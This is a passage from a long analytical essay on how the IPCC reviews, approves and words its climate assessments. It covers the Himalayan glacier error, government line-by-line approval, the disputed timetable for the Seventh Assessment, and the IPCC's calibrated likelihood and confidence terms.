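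The Seventh Assessment has not yet gone through this process. UA.News reported that by October 2026, Working Groups I and II were preparing their first drafts for review and Working Group III was still finishing its first draft.

Two to four review editors oversee each chapter. They attend the meetings where authors discuss comments, advise them on disputes and check that the authors properly consider each substantive comment. If a significant scientific disagreement remains, they must make sure that an annex describes it. They also report in writing to the governments. They cannot rewrite the text themselves, because the lead authors remain responsible for it.

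The IPCC's review editors are not fully independent. The Bureau members who run a working group choose its review editors, and one of the editors is normally a Bureau member. At the National Academies, by contrast, people outside the unit that produces a report oversee its review. But the IPCC, unlike the Academies, publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once the report is finished.

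### The Himalayan glacier error

Because the IPCC had kept these records, the InterAcademy Council could reconstruct how a serious mistake got into the Asia chapter of the 2007 report. The authors wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", if warming continued at its current rate. They contradicted this in the next sentence, writing that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

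The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had not been peer-reviewed. The Hindu traced the claim through that report to a 1999 document from a working group of glaciologists. In June 1999, New Scientist also quoted the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain as saying that the glaciers would vanish within 40 years.

Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz, an ecologist at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, pointed out the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors left both sentences in and later recorded that they had missed his comment. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University wrote that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya appeared to be growing, and gave references. The authors noted that they could not get the papers and would consider them for the final version,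 but did not change the text. Working-group staff had also objected that the section contained only one reference. The authors replied that they had added more.

The Indian government questioned a related sentence in the draft summary for policymakers, about the glaciers shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by the 2030s. It called this a "very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to add a supporting reference or delete it. They removed the sentence from the summary but left the error in the chapter that was supposed to support it. The Hindu inferred that India's reviewers had read only the 20-page summary, not the much longer report.

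Reviewers raised relevant objections, but the review editors failed to make the authors deal with them. The case counts against relying too heavily on regional expertise, since the two outside experts who questioned the passage worked in Israel and Britain. But it is only one case, and the Indian government did catch the problem in the summary's version.

The mistake became a public scandal in January 2010, after the Sunday Times reported on it. *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast* (Hood, 2010) reported that the IPCC had promised to investigate and that one expert said he had warned of the error. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined the 2007 report and concluded that its key findings still stood.

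### What the 2010 review changed

In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the organisation's procedures. Its committee of twelve, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, gathered views from more than 400 people but did not reassess the climate science. The committee judged the process successful overall but found that many participants could not tell how the IPCC chose authors, and that authors often failed to label sources that had not been peer-reviewed.

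The IPCC (2011) responded with revised procedures, agreed at meetings in Abu Dhabi and Kampala. The revisions include written criteria for choosing authors and participants in scoping meetings, and a list of unacceptable sources. Teams for regional chapters should still draw on people from the region, but should also recruit outsiders who can make an essential contribution. Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate* reported that the review had also found no rigorous policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC now checks every author it appoints for such conflicts.

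The IPCC did less about the weaknesses that the glacier error had exposed. The committee wanted review editors to summarize the most serious comments and authors to answer them in detail, so that a point like Saltz's would not get lost among thousands of others. The formal procedures, as amended in 2013, do not include this step. They also drop the instruction to label sources that have not been peer reviewed, although the committee had asked the IPCC to enforce it. Authors must instead check the quality of every source, which the Asia chapter's authors were already required to do but did not.

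The IPCC created a process for correcting published reports. Anyone can report an alleged error to its secretariat, and the current leaders of the working group decide whether to pursue it. If the chapter's authors deny the error, a small review group examines the claim. If necessary, at least three experts who had no part in the chapter then review it. The process covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, so nobody can use it to reopen a finding because of newer research. The 2035 date would have qualified, but the deadlines for a claim disputed at every stage add up to about eight months, which is slow when newspapers have already reported the error.

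## How governments approve IPCC summaries

Once the authors have finished a report, governments must endorse it. The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, which give governments the most control over the shortest text. Delegates "approve" the Summary for Policymakers by discussing it line by line and agreeing on every sentence, in consultation with the authors. They "adopt" the main text of the Synthesis Report after discussing it section by section. They "accept" the chapters and technical summary of a working group's report without negotiating the text. Acceptance signifies that governments consider the text comprehensive, objective and balanced.

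Once governments have approved the summary, authors may change the chapters to make them consistent with it, but they must list the changes in writing so that outsiders can check them. The changes should be small, because the authors should already have confirmed that the chapters support the approved wording.

*The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, traces the procedure to 1990, when delegates from 35 countries spent three days on the first summary of the physical science. Observers from environmental groups and the oil and coal industries also attended and could suggest wording. Governments wrote line-by-line approval into the rules in 1993. During the second assessment, a co-chair asked the observers to leave the speaking to governments.

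### From draft to agreed sentence

A drafting team, usually with two authors from each chapter, writes the summary. Governments comment in writing, and the team revises the draft before a plenary session that normally lasts a week. Delegates often receive the final version only a day before the session opens, and sometimes only an hour. The working group's co-chairs, the scientists who led the assessment, run the session. Each sentence then goes through the steps that *Governmental Approval* sets out in a flowchart:

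1. The sentence appears on a screen. If no delegate asks to speak, it stands.
2. If someone objects, the authors on the podium explain the evidence and may propose new wording, which appears as tracked changes.
3. If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair sends them to a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. It can last for days.
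4. The huddle or contact group brings its wording back to the plenary.
5. If delegates still cannot agree, they can record the disagreement in the summary or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

The authors judge whether a proposed change is consistent with the chapters. In practice, governments cannot impose wording that the authors reject, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But the authors cannot insist on keeping a sentence, so a government that fails to get a finding reworded may still get it removed if the other governments accept this.

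Authors have some informal leverage. The philosopher John Broome, a lead author of the 2014 assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" and reached agreement the next day. But authors can hardly make that threat over every sentence. Some may soften a statement before the session because they know from the written comments which wording a government will refuse.

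Delegates argue over single words because the summaries feed into UN climate negotiations. The 2007 mitigation report contained a table, later called the "Bali Box", that gave figures for how developed and developing countries might share emission cuts. Negotiators in Bali rejected the approach that year, but it still shaped their discussions. Governments therefore have good reason to treat a number or category in a summary as an opening position in the next round of talks.

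### How much governments change

For a long time, most of the evidence on these sessions came from participants' accounts. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) measured how the text changed between the draft that governments received for written comment and the final version, for all eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. Excluding figures and tables, the average 2013–14 summary grew from 8,309 words to 10,518.

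They then classified every change to one summary, from the 2014 report on impacts and adaptation. Of the 886 changes, the authors made 598 before the plenary, while revising the draft in response to written comments. The other 288 came during the session. These were a third of the changes but accounted for 46% of the added length. The researchers assigned each change up to two purposes, and the mix differed between the two stages:

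| Purpose | Share before the plenary | Share during the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |

The approval process did not consistently make the summaries harder to read. Four of the eight improved on the Flesch score, which rewards short words and sentences. Most also became more cohesive, with clearer links between ideas. In an earlier analysis, Barkemeyer and colleagues found that readability often fell, but they counted references to the underlying chapters as ordinary text. All but one of the summaries still used more abstract vocabulary than comparable professionally edited reports.

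The word counts are solid, but the purposes assigned to the changes are more open to dispute. Mach and colleagues assigned them partly from their own knowledge of the session, and one of the researchers, Christopher Field, had served on the IPCC's Bureau and publicly praised the "added value" of approval. A change that a participant classifies as "emphasis" might look like dilution to a critic. If an author weakened a sentence in advance to avoid an argument, the change would count as the author's own.

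They also chose a summary from which relatively little was deleted. Authors and governments deleted 12 words for every 100 added, compared with 33 for the 2014 mitigation summary and 47 for the 2007 summary on impacts. The detailed results therefore describe a fairly cooperative session and may not hold for the sessions that critics complain about most.

### What governments removed in 2014

Although the summary of the 2014 mitigation report grew by 27% overall, it lost three figures, with ten panels in total, that showed greenhouse gas emissions by region or by income group. A section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments also argued over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emission cuts, had worked.

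The regional and income groupings mattered because governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The UN climate treaty had divided countries into developed and developing ones and given the developed countries heavier duties. A graph that sorts countries by income separates the richer developing countries from the poorer ones, which could prompt readers to ask whether the richer ones should do more. Several governments did not want an approved IPCC summary to prompt that question.

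The problem was how the countries were grouped, not the data. Authors can often meet an objection to a sentence by making the sentence more precise, but any way of grouping countries will make some look more responsible than others. After the deletion, the authors could still keep the material in the chapters, but the figures no longer appeared in the document that ministers and journalists read.

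Governments sometimes expand politically sensitive material and sometimes delete it. In the 2013 summary on physical science, a passage on the apparent slowdown in warming grew from 54 words to 128. In 2014, governments approved and expanded a box in the impacts summary about the climate treaty's central aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but a box on the same subject disappeared from the Synthesis Report later that year. Mach and colleagues thought that how a session is chaired helps explain such differences.

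### Two disputes from the sixth cycle

The 2021 argument over "unequivocally" ended better for the authors than the 2014 argument did. The word stayed, and the reworded sentence was narrower but arguably clearer, and it did not weaken the main claim.

Governments have disagreed about what approval commits them to. After governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States had a statement added to the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. At the UN climate summit later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

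### Ownership or interference?

Defenders of line-by-line approval say it gives governments ownership of the science. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the 2007 report because they had approved it. A delegate who has agreed to a sentence will find it harder to dismiss it as a fringe opinion in later negotiations. Delegates also catch wording that is too abstract to be useful. Approval also gives developing countries a chance to challenge how the summaries' drafting authors have framed the subject, which matters because 14 countries supplied 60% of those authors in the last two assessments.

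Critics object that a government can weaken or delete findings that threaten its interests. After the 2014 mitigation session, some authors complained that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. Other critics say that the need for consensus pushes the text towards vague statements that avoid naming the countries or industries responsible. Similar disputes arise over report outlines. In 2025 Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, criticised delegates for trying to remove terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels", according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025).

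Counting changes cannot settle this, because adding an example of flooding and deleting a graph of national emissions may each count as one change. A better test would be to record which government asked for each change and what it stood to gain, and then have independent scientists compare the final wording with the chapter. This is difficult because the sessions are closed. Even this test would not show whether the findings are too mild overall, since the chapters could also be too cautious.

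The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Most changes in the one summary studied closely look harmless or useful, which is evidence against the claim that governments routinely rewrite the science. The best-documented losses involve comparisons between countries and judgements on treaties, where governments have the most at stake. Findings on those subjects that are missing from a summary may still appear in the technical summary or chapters, so readers should check there. The ownership argument has weaker support than its defenders suggest. The American statement of 2018 shows that a government can approve every line and then disown the findings, though governments might have resisted the report even more if they had never approved it.

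### Who sets the calendar

Governments also decide when a report comes out. In earlier cycles they routinely followed the advice of the scientists in charge, according to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026). For the Seventh Assessment, between January 2024 and October 2026, they failed at six sessions in a row (Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa) to agree on dates for the three working group reports, but they agreed in Istanbul that the Synthesis Report should follow by late 2029.

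The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review every five years of countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The second one ends at a UN summit in late 2028. The IPCC's cycles usually take longer than five years, and governments had already failed to settle how to align the two during the previous cycle. In Addis Ababa, a contact group narrowed seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists with their dates:

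| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports ready for the 2028 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

The working group co-chairs proposed Option 1. European countries, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American countries want all three reports published before the stocktake ends. The least developed countries argue that the two reports at risk of delay cover adaptation, finance and the damage these countries already face. UA.News reported that nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors wrote in an open letter that an assessment cannot serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it should inform.

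Option 3 came from submissions by India and Saudi Arabia, and Russia called it "ideal". Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus also favoured 2029 for the second and third reports, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time*. India said that scientists in developing countries need time to take part properly, and that the IPCC does not exist to serve one review. Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews and to a timetable "driven by the political priorities of a select group". Russia wanted enough time for authors to finish their drafts and for others to review them. Kenya also sought more time and stressed the representation of developing countries.

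Some of these concerns are reasonable. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so under Option 1 they would have about three years to finish all three reports. That schedule would also help the stocktake less than its supporters imply, because only the physical science report would be ready when the technical phase ends in June 2028. The other two would still reach governments before the summit.

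The least developed countries have fewer resources than India or Saudi Arabia but want the earlier date, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that developing countries need a later one. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, Zambia thought that the IPCC could meet the 2028 deadline and still include developing countries if it gave those countries more support and avoided overlapping reviews. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions.

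Critics suspect that the governments seeking delay want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. dpa-AFX's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* notes that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China all produce large amounts of oil, gas or coal and oppose demands for tougher climate measures. The dates they request cannot prove this motive, since a ministry short of reviewers could ask for the same schedule as an oil exporter. Offering help and seeing which governments drop their objections could reveal more. Delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat thought could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter. They did not adopt the idea because they could not agree on a budget or a timetable.

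In January 2024, the United States led the push by developed countries for a shorter timetable, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*. Under President Trump, it stayed away from the Hangzhou session in February 2025 and quit the IPCC in January 2026. Its departure left the IPCC without its largest funder and the countries that wanted the reports by 2028 without a powerful ally.

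The timetable dispute then spread to the budget, which depends on how much work the IPCC plans to do each year. The October session ran late, and some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave for flights home. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session with neither question settled, leaving the organisation in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called a "serious funding crisis". Governments met again online from 1 to 3 December and agreed a budget for 2027, so work on the reports can continue. They postponed the decision on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027.

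Under the consensus rule, the reports are likely to come later if governments cannot agree on a date, just as a sentence may be dropped from a summary if they cannot agree on its wording. In Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage*, a former IPCC author accused several governments of using the rule as a "procedural brake". Authors have even less protection on dates than on wording, because they cannot point to a chapter that contradicts a late deadline. Skea had warned before the October session that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed a timetable by the end of 2026.

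## How the IPCC words uncertainty

Many of the sentences that governments approve carry a rating such as "likely" or "high confidence". The IPCC gives these words fixed meanings, a practice it calls calibrated language. Each report makes thousands of claims, and authors from different disciplines and countries can mean quite different things by an everyday word such as "probable". With fixed meanings, chapters on sea level and on crops should use the same word for the same degree of certainty.

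The IPCC first issued common guidance for its 2001 assessment, but the working groups continued to express uncertainty in their own ways. In 2007, Working Group III rated only the evidence and the agreement among experts and did not use the probability terms. In July 2010, scientists from all three groups met in California to agree on one scheme. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out that scheme in four pages. The IPCC used the same note for its Sixth Assessment.

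### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Authors first judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, then rate that evidence as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research agree.

They then judge whether agreement across the scientific community is low, medium or high. Agreement within the chapter team does not raise the rating. Agreement also differs from consistency, because five weak studies may all reach the same result without convincing the field.

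The two judgements give nine combinations, which determine what kind of rating authors should attach:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
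| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

When authors cannot give a confidence level or a probability, they state the terms for evidence and agreement instead, for example "limited evidence, high agreement". The guidance note has no specific instruction for three of the nine combinations of these terms, including "medium evidence, medium agreement".

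Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises with stronger evidence and greater agreement, but no combination of the two has a fixed level. For a finding with medium evidence and high agreement, one team could assign "medium confidence" and another "high confidence", and both would be following the rules.

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to report findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they included them. A summary may therefore be full of "high confidence" findings partly because its authors left out those with lower confidence.

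### The likelihood scale

Authors may use a likelihood term if they can put a probability on an outcome. The starred terms are additional ones from the 2007 reports that authors may still use.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
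| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability can come from statistics, many runs of a climate model or a formal survey of experts. The boundaries between likelihood terms are "fuzzy", so a finding at 65% could still count as likely. Where authors know enough, they should replace the term with a narrower range, such as 90–95%, or the full probability distribution.

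"About as likely as not" expresses an estimated probability, not a lack of knowledge. For example, we know very well that a fair coin has a 50% probability of landing heads. Authors who lack the knowledge to estimate a probability should use the evidence and agreement terms instead.

Authors can also state a finding as fact, without a rating, if the evidence is overwhelming. The IPCC's 2007 report did this when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

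### Choosing a rating

Six criteria, A to F, link the type of rating to how much authors know about a quantity:

| | What authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement terms, without a confidence level |
| B | The direction of change, but little about its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms |
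| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term or probability |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution, or a set of percentiles |

Under E and F, authors should have high or very high confidence in the finding. They do not need to state their confidence unless it is lower, in which case they should. A reader who knows this rule can therefore assume that the authors had at least high confidence in a finding described only as "likely".

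### How authors reach and record a judgement

Each key finding needs a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement and explains how the authors used them to choose the rating. It should cover any standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled conflicting lines of research and what they assumed. Critics can then argue that the authors overlooked a study or trusted a model too much, which is more useful than objecting to the word "likely".

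The IPCC (2005) had already asked for traceable accounts in the 2007 report, before the 2010 note, but the requirement did not prevent the Himalayan glacier error. A rule that authors must show their reasoning therefore works only if someone checks that they did.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to the figures in the previous report. They suggest that each author write down their own estimate of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. Otherwise everyone else may just adjust the figure given by the first or most senior speaker, and the final range may be too narrow.

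This is only a suggestion, and authors do not have to publish their first estimates. A reader who sees a "likely" range cannot tell whether twelve people independently came close to it or eleven deferred to one. Publishing the spread of anonymous estimates would show which happened and would take little extra work.

### A finding worked through the scheme

The 2007 report's projections of global warming came before the note, but they show how authors can turn different kinds of evidence into one rated range. The report estimated how much warmer the 2090s would be than the last two decades of the twentieth century under a given emissions scenario.

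The results came from a coordinated set of large climate models, tests that varied the physics within single models, simpler models, and models that included the carbon cycle. Well-established calculations gave a range for each source, but the sources differed in kind and quality, and no formula existed for combining them.

The IPCC instead used expert judgement to conclude that warming was "likely" to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the large models. An average of 3°C, for example, would give a range of 1.8 to 4.8°C. The range extended further above the average than below it because simulations of the carbon cycle pointed to extra warming.

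This finding falls under criterion D of the 2010 scheme. The authors had several lines of evidence and could give a range, which they judged to have at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. That leaves up to a 34% chance that warming falls outside it. The word "likely" does not show how much of that chance lies above 4.8°C, which matters most to anyone planning for the worst case. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encourage authors to report on the extremes as well.

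The range also applies only if emissions follow the scenario, so it is not a forecast. Most of the work behind it was calculation, but experts used judgement to set its final limits, and another group might have set them differently.

### What "likely" can hide

"Likely" covers probabilities from 66% to 100%, so a "likely" finding may have a one-in-three chance of being wrong or almost none. The note doesn't require authors to write "very likely" when the probability is above 90%, though readers might assume it does and take "likely" to mean 66 to 90%. An engineer might choose a different height for a sea wall if the chance of error were 34% rather than 5%.

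The word "likely" can also mislead when an argument needs several findings to be true at once. Suppose it depends on three independent findings, each with a probability of 66%. The chance that all three are true is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or 29%. On the IPCC's scale that is "unlikely", even though each finding on its own is "likely". With independent findings at 90%, three are all true 73% of the time, and seven are all true only 48% of the time.

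Climate findings are often related, since many rely on the same models. If the three findings at 66% are always true or false together, the chance that all are true stays at 66%. If they tend to exclude one another, it could fall to zero. A reader who does not know how the findings are related cannot work out the combined probability.

The note advises authors to rate a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. Suppose a region has a 66% chance of warming by a certain amount and, if it does, a 66% chance that its harvests will fall. The chance of both is about 44%, so a single "likely" for the whole chain would overstate it. Separate ratings avoid this, but readers have to multiply the probabilities themselves.

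### What readers understand

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public in different countries to put numbers on the likelihood terms in IPCC sentences. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed this and related research. Readers agreed less about a term's meaning when it appeared in an IPCC sentence than when they saw it alone, and they tended to interpret it in line with their existing beliefs. They also disagreed more about positive terms such as "likely" than about negative ones such as "unlikely".

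Readers also tend to interpret the terms as closer to the middle of the scale, taking "very likely" to be less certain than the IPCC intended. Kause and colleagues conclude that the terms may be hard to standardise unless reports print the range beside the word, as in "very likely (90–100%)". Printing the range should reduce both this tendency and the variation between readers.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also note evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the outcome would be. They add that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest that authors report both. Printed numbers can correct a misreading of the word, but probably do less about this effect.

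### What IPCC authors understand

In 2018, Kause and colleagues also surveyed experts about the scheme they were using in the Sixth Assessment and its special reports. Of the 346 people who followed the survey link, many skipped questions.

Physical scientists used the note most. Of the physical scientists who answered, 81% said they always or very frequently followed its advice on confidence, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the 81% represents 13 people.

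The experts then chose confidence levels for combinations of evidence and agreement. As intended, they gave higher ratings when either was stronger, with slightly more weight on evidence. But 88% gave a confidence level even when both were low, although under the note, authors should use only the evidence and agreement terms in that case. The survey's five-point scale may have encouraged this, but most of the experts had clearly not absorbed the rule.

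Finally, the experts gave probability ranges for phrases such as "likely" with "high confidence". An answer counted as accurate if it fell within the official range. When "likely" was paired with "high confidence", 50% of the answers were accurate, compared with 18% when it was paired with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. Among the 111 experts who identified with a single discipline, 29% got none of their eight ranges right.

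The scoring was strict, so an answer of 60–90% for "likely" counted as wrong even though the official boundaries are fuzzy. Still, most of the answers missed the definitions, and they came from the people who write the reports. Kause and colleagues also misstate the ranges, giving "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10% instead of 0–1% in one place and "very likely" as 66–100% in another.

### How often authors use the terms

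O'Reilly reports in *Uncertainty*, citing a 2017 study led by Katharine Mach, that IPCC authors used calibrated language more often in the 2013–14 assessment than in the 2007 one. They also drew on a wider mix of the three scales: evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood. Scott Janzwood found a further increase in the special reports of the sixth cycle.

In 2001, the physical scientists of Working Group I already used both likelihood and confidence terms, while Working Group III adopted calibrated language only in 2007. A rise in the total use of calibrated language across IPCC reports may partly reflect this later adoption.

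High confidence ratings have also become more common since 1990. Climate science has advanced, but the guidance also discourages authors from reporting low-confidence findings. Counting the ratings in the summaries cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers would need to track findings from the first drafts and record which ones the authors dropped.

O'Reilly suggests that authors also add ratings because they expect governments to ask for them. In the 2021 approval session, Saudi Arabia objected that "dominant" was not a calibrated term and preferred "main". It raised points like this repeatedly, which slowed the session and cast doubt on statements that authors could not easily quantify. Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land will keep warming more than the ocean surface. The authors replied that natural variability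 could temporarily mask warming in the near term.

Some authors leave findings out because they expect such disputes. One told Janzwood that having to state a confidence level before a finding goes into the summary is a "reality check". This requirement may remove weak claims, but it can also remove important ones that are hard to rate.

### Do confidence and likelihood overlap?

The main complaint about the scheme is that authors mix up its scales and apply them inconsistently. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that critics made this complaint about the 2013–14 reports and that the IPCC had not updated the framework since.

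Likelihood and confidence are different in principle. A forecaster might give two football teams a 50% chance each after studying them for years, or because he has never heard of either. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but he should have much more confidence in it in the first.

Earlier guidance blurred the difference between confidence and likelihood. In 2005, the IPCC defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "very high confidence" as at least 9 in 10. It defined "very likely" as a probability of more than 90%, which is almost the same as "very high confidence". In its 2010 note, the IPCC removed the numbers from the confidence scale and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. But it kept the names of the levels, and authors who had learned the old definitions may have continued to use them.

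Janzwood's interviews suggest that the confusion between confidence and likelihood persisted. According to Kause and colleagues, some authors told him they treated the two as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgement on the quality of a likelihood estimate. In the survey, "medium confidence" shifted the experts' probability ranges towards 50%, which suggests the same confusion.

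That pull may be reasonable. Suppose a model gives a result an 80% chance of being true. If you think the model has a 50% chance of being sound, and you would guess 50% if it isn't, your own probability is the average of the two, 65%. An author who reasons this way has already included doubt about the model in the probability. If "medium confidence" is printed beside it, readers may subtract the same doubt again.

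The problem is worse in the social sciences, where people choose and react and scholars disagree about basic assumptions. One expert asked in the survey, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" O'Reilly argues that requiring ratings for key findings pushes aside research that does not fit the scheme, such as small ethnographic studies and Indigenous knowledge. Critics also say the scheme's cautious wording understates risk.

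Defenders reply that a flawed common scale is better than letting each author choose their own words. This is plausible, since people interpret ordinary probability words very differently. But the survey did not include a group that used ordinary words, so it cannot show how much the scale helps. A direct test would give authors the same evidence, have half use the official terms and half their own, and ask readers what each version meant.

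The survey's bad results give the defenders a better argument. The survey could show that half the answers for "likely" missed its range only because "likely" has a defined range. A definition allows people to notice mistakes and correct them through training.

The evidence therefore supports keeping a common scale, but does not show that the IPCC needs both scales in one sentence. Mastrandrea and colleagues expected authors to present either a confidence level or a quantified uncertainty in most cases. Following that advice more strictly and printing the numbers with every likelihood term would probably help readers outside the field more than refining the grid again. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, published the day the IPCC released its 2014 report on climate impacts, questioned whether the IPCC's careful wording always made matters clearer.

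### Has the guidance changed for the Seventh Assessment?

The IPCC does not appear to have revised the note for its Seventh Assessment. The IPCC (2025) listed twelve cross-cutting topics from the December 2024 scoping meeting, including finance, scenarios and tipping points, but the wording of uncertainty was not among them.

The question came up again in February 2026 at a workshop on assessment methods in Reading, England. The IPCC (2026) said the workshop would provide "critical guidance" for the next assessment's authors. One of its aims was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen assessments, including their treatment of uncertainty. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for participants, which governments had not endorsed, still cited the 2010 note as the basis for confidence ratings. It described GRADE, the medical system with four levels of certainty, as complementary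 and suggested that the IPCC add more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence.

A few weeks earlier, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues made such a proposal in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They argue that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement when they should come from a process that others could repeat. For studies of how well climate policies have worked, they recommend basing the ratings on systematic reviews. Their co-authors include Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note.

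This would make it easier to see why two teams reached different ratings. It suits questions on which researchers have published many comparable studies, such as the effect of carbon taxes. It is less useful for judging a possible ice-sheet collapse, where authors must combine physics, old climate records and a few models.

The IPCC's workshop material also rejects using AI systems to assign the ratings. It cites research that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident and that specialised models struggle to capture the reasoning behind the levels.

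### Do "very likely" findings come true?

If authors use the scale correctly, at least 90% of their "very likely" findings should turn out to be true. Researchers have mostly studied how authors use the scheme's terms and how readers understand them. Kause and colleagues discuss many such studies but none that compares the ratings with what later happened.

A few findings are easy to check. For example, the IPCC judged it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 would be more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 level. Anyone will be able to check this in 2036. But a single result is weak evidence of whether the rating was right, because "very unlikely" allows for a chance of up to 10%.

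A useful test would need many findings. If researchers checked 20 independent "very likely" findings, each with a true probability of 90%, they would expect 18 to be correct, but there would be a 13% chance that 16 or fewer were. They would also expect 16 to be correct if the IPCC were overconfident and the true probability were 80%. Many findings rely on the same models, so one shared error could make several wrong together, and researchers would need to check even more findings.

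Most findings are harder to score. Some concern the end of the century, and others apply only under an emissions scenario that the world may not follow. Findings about what caused past warming can't be checked against a future outcome.

The scale also limits what the test can show. Because "very likely" extends to 100%, a perfect record would be consistent with it even if the authors could have used a stronger term. A test could therefore show that authors were overconfident, but it could not easily show that they were too cautious unless they published specific probabilities.

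Later assessments are a weaker check. In 2007 the IPCC said most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was "very likely" due to the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity. By 2021 it stated as fact that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The earlier finding held up as evidence accumulated, which counts in its favour. But the later authors started from the earlier reports, and the 2010 note warns that groups tend to stay too close to previous estimates.

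## Expert panels and systematic reviews in medicine

Researchers can test expert judgement more easily in medicine than in climate science. They can compare a textbook's advice with the trials available when the book was written, or give several panels the same question and see whether their answers match. These tests are part of the reason medical bodies now usually have one group summarise the evidence and another make the recommendation.

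### The NIH consensus conference

The NIH held its first consensus conference, on detecting breast cancer, in September 1977. According to *Consensus development*, a historical note on the programme, the NIH took "consensus" to mean the collective opinion of most of those concerned.

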